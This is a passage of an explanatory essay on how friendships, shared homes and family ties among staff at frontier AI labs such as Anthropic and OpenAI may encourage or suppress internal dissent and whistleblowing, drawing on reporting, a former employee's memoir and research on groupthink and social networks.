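# How personal ties among AI lab staff affect dissent and disclosure

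## Personal ties at AI labs and the ways staff can object

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Many of their staff also know one another outside work as friends, housemates, partners or, in a few cases, relatives. Many also share a mission, a purpose beyond profit that they regard as part of who they are. At some labs, staff believe that advanced AI could end humanity or greatly improve its prospects, and that their own work may help decide which.

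An employee who thinks her lab is doing something dangerous can object, resign in protest or tell somebody outside. People disagree about whether friendships with colleagues make her more or less likely to do so. One view is that close ties keep people quiet because they could lose friends by objecting. Another is that close ties help people speak, because a worried employee has someone she trusts to check her reasoning and act alongside her. A third is that who speaks up depends mostly on company shares, contracts and the law, rather than friendship.

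Outsiders get much of what they know about safety inside AI labs from staff. Labs publish safety reports, but they also decide what goes into them. In one small example, Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that the company had hired a close relative of its two most senior leaders to work on its main safety policy. Anthropic had not announced the hire. Two people with direct knowledge described the job to the reporters anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss company matters, and Anthropic confirmed it. The public therefore learned of the hire partly through employees or associates who spoke without permission.

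### What a worried employee can do

An employee who thinks her lab is reckless has roughly six options. She can keep her doubts to herself or share them only at home. She can raise them with colleagues, managers or the board, which is internal dissent. She can resign without giving a reason, or resign and publicly explain why, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026. She can report her concerns to a regulator. Or she can leak, which usually means talking to a journalist who agrees to withhold her name.

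The economist Albert Hirschman sorted responses to a failing organization into voice (trying to change it) and exit (leaving it). Internal dissent is voice, a silent resignation is exit, and a public resignation is both. Staff can disclose a concern or blow the whistle either while employed or after leaving. Disclosure means telling a regulator, a journalist or the public about a concern. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing by one's own organization or colleagues to someone inside or outside it who may be able to stop it. An engineer who tells the board about falsified test results is blowing the whistle but not making a disclosure in this sense. A researcher who quits and writes that the whole industry is moving too fast has disclosed a concern, but it is hard to identify any wrongdoing, since training a powerful model is generally legal.

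Friendship could encourage or discourage these acts. A person who lives with two colleagues can confide in them the same evening, but they may also talk her out of it. Internal dissent is harder if the plan she dislikes is a friend's, though easier if a friend will back her in the meeting. A silent resignation spares everybody's feelings, so it is the likely choice for someone who has lost faith in the company but still likes the people. Going public is harder on friendships because it implies that the friends who stayed are helping to do something terrible. A leaker has to deceive her friends every day, and the circle is small enough that they might guess it was her. A report to a regulator may require the same secrecy, and investigators may then want to interview the friends.

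This makes the evidence awkward to read. If researchers counted only public disclosures, a lab where friends argue fiercely and fix the problem would look just like a lab where nobody dares to speak. Silence after a resignation is ambiguous too. The person may be protecting friends, or she may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids her to criticize the company. And someone who stays on and says nothing may simply be waiting for her shares to vest. (Vesting is the schedule by which an employee comes to own the shares the company promised.)

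People often go through several of these acts in sequence. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and recorded what each person did and why. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organization and half went straight outside, but by the last report more than 80% had gone outside. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Employers retaliated in between 57% and 67% of cases, and social pressure was one of the common deterrents.

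The percentages apply poorly to AI labs. Everyone in the sample eventually reported, and most became well known for it, so people who kept quiet for a friend's sake are missing. Beri and Baker did collect notes on colleagues who knew and chose not to report, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but they judged the notes too sparse and imprecise to release. The median organization also had about 38,000 employees, far more than a startup where everyone knows each other. The finding that people tend to report internally before going outside is more reliable, since an earlier study without the same bias toward famous cases also found it. If labs follow that pattern, the first conversation matters a great deal. A friendship that stops someone from going to her manager may also prevent any later reports, while one that gets the manager to fix the problem would make them unnecessary.

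### Dense ties

A group has dense ties when most of its members know one another personally, often in several roles at once. Density is the number of ties that exist divided by the number that could exist. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If 36 of those pairs are friends, the density is 36/45, or 0.8.

Suppose two of the ten fall out over safety. Each of the other eight has about a 0.8 chance of being friends with the first person and the same chance with the second. If those chances are independent, about five people (8 × 0.8 × 0.8) are friends with both, and they have to take a side, mediate, or pretend they haven't noticed. At a density of 0.1, the expected number of mutual friends is only 0.08, so the quarrel usually stays between the two people.

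The measure leaves out how many roles each tie carries, which may matter more for dissent. Somebody who opposes a person who is only a colleague risks an awkward meeting and perhaps a worse performance review. If the colleague is also her housemate and close friend, she can't get away from the disagreement by going home. If it goes badly, she may have to find a new place to live and new friends as well as a new job. She also knows that he is sincere and means no harm, which makes it harder for her to believe that what he is doing is reckless than it would be for a stranger judging only his work.

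She can still tell her housemate at eleven at night that the project frightens her, which she would never say to a vice president in a scheduled meeting. But because their roles overlap, she has more to lose if she keeps objecting after he has heard her out and disagreed.

Density also differs from cohesion, which is how strongly members are attached to one another and to the group. Ten people in an accounting office may all know each other without feeling much loyalty, while members of a religious order may feel intense loyalty to thousands of people they have never met. Sociologists have mostly looked for density and cohesion together in high-commitment organizations, which hold their members more by attachment and shared belief than by pay or rules. The labs don't fit this category neatly, because some of them have strong shared beliefs and also pay extremely well.

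### Families and shared homes

Public information about personal ties among AI lab staff falls into three grades. First-hand accounts come from the people involved or their organization. Reporting is what journalists have established from documents or from people in a position to know. The many anonymous posts and third-hand stories are rumor.

The best-documented ties connect OpenAI, Anthropic and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy was one of the largest funders in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and that was influential among early AI safety staff. As part of the arrangement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one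 other director oversaw the company's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

That is first-hand evidence of a tie with unusually many roles. Karnofsky was Amodei's housemate, his future brother-in-law, the head of an organization he advised, a source of money for his employer and now one of its directors. The newsletter studioalpha calls the place a San Francisco group house, meaning a home shared by unrelated adults, often from the same profession or movement. The newsletter is a weak source for the label, but the arrangement fits the definition.

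Living in such a household would make it easier for a researcher to raise a safety worry, because they could talk to a director at home. Most employees of any company don't have that kind of access. Friendship within the household would also make it harder for a researcher who lived elsewhere to object to Amodei's own project, because they would have had to take the worry to Amodei's housemate. The disclosure covers only the relationships, so it is unknown whether anyone used this access or avoided it.

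The Amodei siblings were among a group that left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, where Dario became chief executive and Daniela president. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. According to Mathews and Goldman, he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models. Anthropic told them that his title is "member of technical staff" and that he reports to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, which puts at least one person between him and his wife in the reporting line. Mathews and Goldman counted three close family members in influential roles at the company at the time.

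An employee who thinks the policy is too weak is therefore criticizing the work of the president's husband, who is also the chief executive's brother-in-law. If she takes her objection to the board, both siblings are directors there, alongside five people from outside the company, according to an organization chart that Palazzolo, a technology reporter, updated in May 2026. An employee might reasonably expect an objection to hurt someone's feelings, but these ties don't show that anyone at Anthropic has held one back.

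Open Philanthropy asks staff who investigate grants to disclose any family members, romantic partners and close friends connected to those grants, along with former employers and mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers then decide which conflicts are material and require precautions. A lab could, with little effort, adopt the same process for people who decide on releases or hear internal complaints.

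In another case, at OpenAI, a personal tie seems to have directly affected a dispute. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, announced in 2019 that he had held his civil wedding at the company's office and that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, had officiated. In November 2023 Sutskever joined three other directors in dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, but changed his mind within days. The Wall Street Journal reported that he did so after long discussions with employees and an emotional conversation in which Brockman's wife, Anna, wept and pleaded with him. Sutskever also had other reasons to give way, since nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave that weekend. Still, this is a rare example of someone who objected to a colleague's leadership and then had to face a mutual friend about it.

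Friendship also played a part in the founding of Google DeepMind in 2010. Mustafa Suleyman, one of its three founders, knew another, Demis Hassabis, through Hassabis's younger brother. But one of the two has since left, and a friendship between founders is weak evidence about staff today. There is little public evidence about friendships and households among staff at xAI, Elon Musk's lab, but that does not show that people there are less close. Anthropic attracts reporters partly because it has talked constantly about its culture and first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

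Social ties also extend beyond the companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and at the AI labs, understood what was coming. This is one insider's impression, and he was counting people who shared an outlook, not necessarily friends. But a few hundred is about the size of a secondary school, where most people can know most others at least by name. Journalists have also described circles in Berkeley, close to effective altruism, in which people live together, date and work on AI risk. Those accounts are individual stories and don't establish how many lab employees live that way.

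### Hiring for friends and for belief

Recruitment can create many personal ties among staff without anyone intending it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. People from such small communities tend to have friends at the company before they join. The founders had worked together at OpenAI, and Palazzolo's chart shows OpenAI alumni in various departments.

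Anthropic also selects staff for their beliefs, and the evidence for this is unusually good. For an account in November 2026, The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos, including current and former employees. The extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) describe a "culture interview" that recruits had to pass even for back-office and policy jobs. Former employees told the newspaper about the interview, and an archived copy of the company's careers page from 2022 supports their account. A hiring manager texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The manager was presumably joking, but the joke probably reflected something they had noticed.

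The Information, a technology news site, reported much the same from candidates. Most firms use a behavioral interview to check that a candidate can get along with people. Candidates said Anthropic's version carried more weight and focused more on ethics, and a recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants got through it unscathed. Some researchers in the field described Anthropic's workforce as "cultish". The engineer added that recruiters also ask many candidates' former colleagues and friends about their character. These checks affect dissent in a way the other practices don't, because in a small field a recruiter may later call a friend in whom a critic has confided.

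According to posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company's stock went to zero. The news site Axios reported on the posts, but two summaries of its article differ. Outlook Business says two former employees disputed that the question is part of the process, while The State of AI says two former employees called the question new. Both summaries can't be accurate unless Axios found four people, so the stock question is best treated as a rumor. There is first-hand evidence that the company holds some kind of culture interview. Daniela Amodei has said in a public video that it has done so since its early days.

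The Post's account of the beliefs that new staff encounter at Anthropic gives some idea of what the interviews select for. These beliefs include that AI that supersedes humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's development of it, and that Anthropic's model Claude might be conscious. Dario Amodei spreads his thinking through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company. In a 2022 internal memo, made public through court records, he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. An employee who left in 2026 described an attitude that gathering great power is responsible because responsible people are gathering it.

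Hiring people because they care about catastrophe could make dissent more or less likely. Such employees will care if they come to think the company is causing one, but they may also have already accepted its main reasons for continuing its work when they interviewed. The former employees who spoke to the Post were willing to disclose information, but on condition of anonymity because they feared retaliation from the company, which is a different concern from hurting their friends.

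### Growth, and a quarrel with old friends

Anthropic can't have kept the density of personal ties it had as a small company. Palazzolo puts its headcount at roughly 300 in December 2023 and around 3,000 in May 2026, and Nolan puts it at more than 5,000 by late November 2026. If the counts are comparable, at most about 6% of today's staff were there three years ago, and about two in five arrived within the last six months.

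Friendship density falls as a company grows if each employee's number of friends stays the same. If every employee has 30 friends at work regardless of the company's size, which is a generous assumption, then at a company of 300 people, each has 299 colleagues and the density is 30/299, or about 0.1. At 5,000 people, it is 30/4,999, or 0.006. To match the 0.8 density of the ten friends, each employee in a company of 5,000 would need about 4,000 friends.

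But an average over the whole company can mislead. The ten friends can still have a density of 0.8 among themselves in a company of 5,000, and the effect on dissent depends heavily on which ten they are. If they are scattered through the sales department, the company's growth has probably made dissent over safety less personal. If they are the founders, or the team that decides whether a model is safe to release, a recently hired researcher who objects faces a group that is as close-knit as ever and that she doesn't belong to. The early ties at Anthropic are of this second kind, since they connect founders, relatives and people from the safety community, and at least the founders and relatives still hold senior posts.

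Anthropic's leadership clearly cares why people work there. In remarks that Fortune (2026) published in February, Dario Amodei said the company had done very well, if not perfectly, at getting staff to believe in its purpose and to trust one another's motives for being there. He said that people at other AI companies, which he did not name, work against one another. By August he reportedly worried that new hires were not there for the mission at all, according to Landymore (2026). That worry is much milder than the article's headline, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*. Outlook Business mentions that some candidates now pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Interviews are a poor test of what candidates believe if they can rehearse their answers.

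Trust among staff used to help keep internal discussions confidential. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, describes how Amodei discussed his thoughts openly on Slack, the company's internal chat system, relying on employees to keep them confidential, and continued to do so as the company became huge. In a group of a few dozen, passing such a message to a reporter would have meant betraying people the leaker knew, whereas in a company of thousands it mostly means breaking a rule. This change would probably lead to more leaks, but a company of 5,000 also has many more potential leakers than a company of 50, so a rise in leaks would not by itself show that weaker friendships were the cause.

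Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and that it set out to create "a race to the top on safety". None of these accounts, about Anthropic or any other lab, includes a count of friendships or shared homes. To get one, somebody would need the labs' permission to ask staff whom they live with and whom they would call in a crisis. Beri and Baker note that there are only a few empirical studies even of whistleblowing in general.

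For most of its history, Anthropic counted AI safety researchers and policy experts among its closest outside allies, but in the run-up to the share sale some prominent ones openly broke with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a standards organization, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI.

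While the AI safety movement and the company were allies, a researcher who came from the safety community had friends at work and elsewhere in AI safety who mostly wanted the same thing from her. Now some of her friends outside the company think she should leave, or at least say something, but her friends at work would be hurt if she did, so she can lose friends whether she speaks or stays quiet.

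## The case that close ties keep staff silent

People who think close ties keep lab staff quiet often use religious language. An investor in Anthropic described Dario Amodei as more a religious leader than a chief executive, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, the British columnist Matthew d’Ancona (2026) wrote that the "collective presumption" of brilliant young people with enormous power can lead them to "cult-like and even explicitly religious places".

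These critics were looking at different things. The investors who spoke to The Information complained that Amodei would not take advice even from experienced technology executives. That is evidence about how he treats investors, but he might still listen to his researchers. D'Ancona writes as an outsider about the company's confidence in its own virtue. He also reports that the average employee was worth $59 million at the opening price on the first day of trading, which would be a reason to keep quiet at any company, whether or not its staff were close.

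The Washington Post's account from insiders, excerpted on Slashdot, describes a tight-knit staff who call themselves Ants and believe that the company and Amodei know what is best for the world. According to 凤凰网, staff also jokingly call his talks "Dario Vision Quests", and some have teased him about his obsession with Sam Altman. Staff who tease him are not wholly in awe of him, but teasing him is much easier than telling him to stop training a model.

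In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, argues that people there will generally do whatever increases the company's power, provided it doesn't make them look like the bad guys. He thinks they sincerely want to be seen as good by themselves, by each other and by thinkers they admire. If he is right, an employee who says the company is doing harm threatens her colleagues' opinion of themselves, when she also wants those colleagues to think well of her.

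The argument that close ties keep staff silent needs only four ordinary claims: an objector may lose several things at once, word of her disloyalty spreads fast, colleagues mistake each other's silence for agreement, and friends who share an assumption stop questioning it. The word "cult" is too broad to help test these claims, because it covers everything from odd beliefs to physical confinement.

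### Losing friends, home and work together

In a 1988 article, *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, the sociologist James Coleman used New York's diamond wholesalers as an example of how overlapping ties control behavior. The wholesalers handed one another bags of valuable stones to inspect in private, without formal insurance against theft. Many lived in the same part of Brooklyn, married into one another's families and attended the same synagogues. A merchant who stole a stone would have lost his family, religious community and trade, so hardly anyone needed a contract.

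Coleman admired the diamond merchants' arrangement, which saved them a great deal in legal fees. But he also noted that strong norms can discourage unusual acts that would benefit everyone, as well as harmful ones. The merchants' community could presumably have punished a member who reported a popular colleague to the police as easily as it could punish a thief.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in five chance that objecting to a release will end badly for her. If her friends have nothing to do with the lab, they can put her up and introduce her to other employers. If they are her colleagues and housemates, she has the same one in five chance of losing her job, home and friends together, and the people who would normally help her recover are the ones she has fallen out with. For the same reason, financial advisers tell people not to keep all their savings in their employer's shares.

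The argument is strongest for someone who lives in a shared house and works in a field with few employers, and weaker for an engineer whom several labs want to hire. When Vendrov joined Anthropic, he also had an offer of a two-month contract at OpenAI, where he would have worked with a friend. There is also little public evidence that anyone at a lab has lost a home or a circle of friends after objecting, though people might not publicize such a loss.

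### Gossip and cheap punishment

Friends can only punish disloyalty that they hear about. Coleman said a network has closure when the people affected by someone's actions know one another. Suppose two colleagues resent a researcher for talking to a journalist. If they are strangers, each has to decide alone whether to snub her and risk looking petty, but if they know each other, they can agree that she behaved badly. Neither then has to do much. One might stop inviting her to dinner, and the other might not recommend her for the next project.

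Ronald Burt, a University of Chicago sociologist who has studied networks inside companies for decades, explains in *Network Structure of Advantage* (2012) that members of a closed network are more likely to detect what someone has done because they have more channels of communication. In a group of ten people who all talk to each other, someone who sees a colleague meeting a reporter can tell the other eight directly. If only a tenth of the possible ties existed, the witness would on average know fewer than one of those eight. Reputations also last longer in closed networks, according to the abstract of one of Burt's chapters on beSpacific.

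Burt doubted, however, that all this talk makes people better informed. The blog post *Bandwidth and Echo* quotes his two competing hypotheses. The "bandwidth" hypothesis is that closure improves the flow of information. The "echo" hypothesis is that people choose what to disclose in casual conversation, so a closed network mostly reinforces what its members already think. For example, three friends who suspect a colleague of leaking will each mention an incident that fits the suspicion and politely leave out those that don't. Each friend hears three suspicious stories and feels surer, although none of them knows whether she leaked anything.

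Gossip among mutual contacts can also work in a dissenter's favor. In a 1995 study of managers at a large technology company, Burt and Marc Knez found that mutual contacts increased trust between people who were already close and increased distrust between people who weren't. Gossip may therefore lead colleagues to see a popular founder who objects to a release as principled, and a recent hire who makes the same objection as difficult. At a lab that has grown very fast, most people are closer to the recent hire's position. They also have reason to worry about their next job, because Anthropic's recruiters reportedly ask candidates' friends and former colleagues about their character.

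A mathematical model of gossip suggests how a group could push out a dissenter and feel closer afterward. In *The effect of gossip on social networks*, Shaw, Tsvetkova and Daneshvar (2010) assume that when A gossips to B about C, the tie between A and B gets stronger and C's ties to both of them get weaker. In an isolated trio, one tie gains and two lose, and gossip destroys such trios in the model. But in a group of ten friends, a rumor about one member weakens her nine ties and could strengthen the 36 ties among the other nine people if they all discuss it. Shaw and colleagues found that gossip strengthens large, dense clusters when it spreads through them. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has tested it at a lab.

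### Misread silence and shared assumptions

Staff may also stay silent because they wrongly believe they are alone in their doubts. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Suppose ten people are in a meeting about releasing a model, and six of them privately think it is too early. Each of the six would object if she thought that at least three others agreed with her. She has five allies, but she sees nine people not objecting and assumes she has none, so the release goes ahead with everyone appearing to support it.

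Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented the error in 1993 among Princeton students, who were, on average, less comfortable with the heavy drinking on campus than they believed other students to be. In a 2005 study, James Westphal and Michael Bednar found it in a setting closer to an AI lab, the boards of American corporations. At companies that were performing poorly, outside directors underestimated how many of their fellow directors shared their worries about strategy, and this made them less likely to raise those worries in meetings.

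Pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly assume that others don't share their doubts, fits poorly with the view that friendship silences people. Westphal and Bednar reported that friendships among outside directors reduced it, presumably because friends tell each other in private what they wouldn't say in a meeting. It is probably most harmful among colleagues who are polite but not close. It could still occur among friends if having the doubt feels disloyal, because each would then hide it even in private.

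The last mechanism is that close ties can keep staff from thinking of objections at all. According to *Neighbor Networks*, Chicago Booth's account of Burt's work, members of a closed group encounter little variation in opinion and behavior. They think less about alternatives and get better and more efficient at what they already do. Many lab staff accept that somebody will build superhuman AI regardless, so a careful company had better do it first. People who agree on that can argue at length about which tests a model should pass without anyone asking whether to build it. They may feel free to speak, in which case an anonymous survey asking whether they were afraid to object would not detect the problem.

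Staff at frontier labs can hardly avoid hearing that premise attacked, however, because critics dispute it online every day and sometimes protest outside the office. But in a closed social circle, staff may never hear the criticism from someone who knows the details and whose judgment they trust. A researcher with one close friend among the critics may therefore be more likely to question the premise than a colleague who reads a hundred of the critics' posts.

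### Groupthink and its tests

The psychologist Irving Janis combined several of these ideas in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He wanted to know how able advisers had approved disastrous plans such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He concluded that members of a close group can want unanimity so badly that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically.

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who advised President Kennedy, opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion in memos but said little in the decisive meetings, and later reproached himself for it. At a birthday party, the president's brother Robert had taken him aside and told him that the president had decided and everyone should now help. The psychologist Irving Janis called someone who shields a leader from doubts in this way a "mindguard". Colleagues at AI labs also meet at parties, and a request to drop an objection can come as friendly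 advice.

Janis thought cohesion led to groupthink only in combination with other conditions. These include isolation from outsiders, members who share a background and ideology, a leader who announces a preference early, and the lack of a set method for comparing options. Stress increases the risk, especially when members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. In groupthink, members censor themselves, pressure anyone who disagrees and take the group's morality for granted.

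He also pointed to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when many of the same advisers served the same president and did much better. Kennedy had changed the procedure by encouraging them to challenge each other's assumptions and by staying away from some meetings so that they would talk freely.

Psychologists who tested Janis's theory found the least support for its claim about cohesion. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave a problem to student teams of either acquaintances or strangers, under leaders who either invited discussion or pushed their own solution. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether members already knew each other made no clear difference. Carrie Leana ran a similar experiment in 1985 and found that members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what Janis would predict.

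Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had raters score accounts of the government decisions that Janis had discussed. Faults in a group's structure and procedure predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion did not.

Cohesion did harm group decisions under particular conditions. Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) found that groups with a strong shared identity made poorer decisions when they also faced a threat to their reputation. Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) pooled the available experiments and found that cohesion had little overall effect on the quality of decisions. Cohesion tended to make decisions worse when Janis's other conditions were present, and when it was based on members liking one another. Cohesion based on commitment to the task tended to make them better.

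These results carry over to labs only loosely. Students who meet for an hour can't lose their homes by disagreeing, so the experiments don't test the first mechanism. Most of them also measured the quality of a decision rather than whether anyone dared to object. Lab staff tend to both like their colleagues and care about the task, and these had opposite effects in Mullen's results. But the tests do suggest looking at leaders before friendships. Some of Janis's other conditions are easy to recognize at the labs. Anthropic selects staff partly for their beliefs, its chief executive tells the whole company what he thinks twice a month, and everyone works under the pressure of a race. A lab could change some of these conditions without asking staff to give up their friendships.

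### Vendrov at Anthropic

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is the most detailed first-hand account of silence at a lab. It covers October 2022 to May 2023. About forty people worked at the office when Vendrov started, few enough for everyone to know everyone. He warns readers not to take his account as a description of "what Anthropic is like". He had a junior role, wrote down very little at the time and gives only the gist of conversations. He also chose emotionally intense moments, because he remembers those best and can share them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. The account would therefore probably leave out a calm meeting in which somebody raised a technical objection and won.

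At lunch one day, someone said they were all there because they worried about x-risk (threats to humanity's survival). Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

The pause suggests that the group expected a different answer from the teammate. But he still spoke, and Vendrov doesn't record any consequences. His remark also broke the norm by showing too little concern about danger. A colleague who said the company was being reckless would have been appealing to a belief that everyone at the table was supposed to share, and might have been received more warmly. The scene is decent evidence of a norm, but it only weakly supports the claim that staff could not raise safety concerns.

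By November, Vendrov had serious doubts. The company was pursuing what he considered boring uses, such as automating customer support, to raise money and train bigger models, and he didn't see how its approach to alignment would work for more powerful systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, he writes, and the leadership was "very responsive to criticism". He also knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too much, and he concludes, "I swallow my doubts."

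He doesn't give fear of losing friends or his job as a reason. He seems to have deferred to people he admired, which is harder to remedy than fear, because a promise not to retaliate would have made no difference to him. In December a friend told him at the opera that he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. (He doesn't say whether she worked there.) He agreed, but thought he needed to work harder and find better evidence, since he couldn't win any of the arguments. He was evidently not entirely silent, then, but he took losing as a sign that his own reasoning was at fault. That fits the fourth mechanism best, because someone surrounded by clever people who share a premise will find it very hard to win an argument against it.

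Vendrov's colleagues were open, but his manager was less helpful. When Vendrov told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work more hours so that he could fit them in alongside the company's projects.

Unable to sleep at two in the morning, Vendrov messaged a man he had never met about his strangest and deepest worry, that the labs were filling the world with AI "traumatized bureaucrats". The man referred him to a friend, who knew the Anthropic co-founder who had recruited Vendrov. The friend said that he knew the co-founder well and didn't trust him at all. Vendrov later considered reporting the conversation to Anthropic's security staff, but decided that he hadn't revealed anything confidential. This supports the view that colleagues can be the wrong audience for a fundamental doubt. The friend's connection to the co-founder also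 shows how closed the field was.

Before Vendrov joined, a recruiter had also asked him to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. He agreed, though it was unclear to him whether the job depended on his answer. He doesn't connect the pledge to his later silence, but communes have also asked new members for sacrifices, and such sacrifices sometimes bind people to a group. He published the memoir more than three years after the events and said he hoped it would encourage former colleagues and people at other labs to add their own.

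### The letter from OpenAI's staff

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, employees signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign, and said they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft. They wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company". Tech Monitor reported an early count of 505 signatories out of 700 employees. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 out of about 770, or 94%, and askhoma.pages.dev's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gave the highest count, more than 730.

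Such near-unanimity could mean that nearly everyone agreed or that nobody wanted to be seen disagreeing. The names were not secret, and journalists quickly identified Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, among the signers. Based on the later total of 770 employees, about 265 had not signed at the first count, but only about 45 had not signed when the count reached 725. Each new signature made the remaining holdouts easier to identify, and they would be working for Altman again if he came back, as he did within days.

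Some employees felt pressure to sign, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Wccftech. It also says the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, since most employees didn't want to work there. Staff also put growing pressure on Sutskever over the weekend to change sides, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). These accounts don't show how many of the 700 or so signatures resulted from pressure.

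Leopold Aschenbrenner refused to sign the letter. He agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it, according to the blogger thezvi's summary, in *OpenAI #8*, of a 2024 podcast interview with Aschenbrenner. He too said there was pressure to sign. OpenAI later fired him, though not necessarily for refusing to sign. He attributes the firing to security concerns he had raised with the board, while the company alleged that he had shared sensitive information, which he denies. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also reports his claim that the company questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company". His account is one side of a dispute, and the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, introduced him as a friend. thezvi noted that OpenAI had not replied more than a week later.

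Money is a rival explanation for the signatures. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and the money had not yet arrived. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, while South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* said more cautiously that his absence could jeopardize it. An employee with valuable shares therefore had a strong reason to sign even if she had no friends at the company.

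Many of the employees who signed the letter probably also meant it. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* credits the goodwill and faith Altman had built up among staff. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, had resigned in solidarity on the Friday he was dismissed, before colleagues could have pressed them to sign anything. The directors had not clearly explained why they dismissed Altman, so even employees inclined to trust them had little basis for doing so.

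The explanations can also combine. If the share sale depended on Altman's return, and his return depended on a convincing threat, then a colleague who refused to sign was putting everyone else's money at risk, so the others had a motive to pressure her to sign. They may have applied that pressure through friendships. A secret ballot would have separated private opinion from public signatures, and a list showing each signer's shareholding and hour of signing would have helped test the other explanations, but no such data are public.

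Whatever their motives, OpenAI's staff defied their own board within three days, so close ties had not made them incapable of dissent. But three of the four directors did not work at the company. An employee who thought the board was right would have had to disagree with nearly everybody she worked with.

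## The case that close ties help staff speak up

People who think friendship helps dissent start with the example of OpenAI's staff, who defied their board as a group. Few of them would probably have done it alone. An employee with a doubt about safety rarely takes it straight to the chief executive. She first mentions it to someone she trusts, and if he agrees, two people share the doubt.

A friend may also help a researcher by telling her that she is wrong. Suppose that over a few years she has ten worries about her lab's models, three of them sound. If she takes all ten to her manager, she will usually be wrong and he will learn to ignore her. Suppose she instead tries them first on a friend who knows the systems. He talks her out of six of the seven mistaken worries and, wrongly, one of the three sound ones. She then raises three worries, two of them sound, and her manager has good reason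 to listen. But she has also dropped a sound worry, and if her friend shares the company's assumptions, it is likely to be the one that challenged them.

Even one ally makes an unpopular opinion much easier to state. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants who faced the group alone gave that wrong answer in about 37% of trials. When one other person answered correctly, they did so a quarter as often. The stakes were trivial and the ally was a stranger, but a friend at work should be at least as reassuring.

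Allies also make it riskier for a manager to punish someone for speaking up. A manager can dismiss one engineer as difficult, but if five good engineers make the same complaint, the manager has to answer it or risk losing the team. The staff of several labs who signed an open letter in 2024 presumably wanted some of this protection.

### Edmondson's hospital units

The best-known evidence that people speak up when they feel safe with their colleagues comes from hospitals. In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a researcher at Harvard, joined a team that was counting drug errors. The team counted more errors in units with better teamwork, the opposite of what she had expected.

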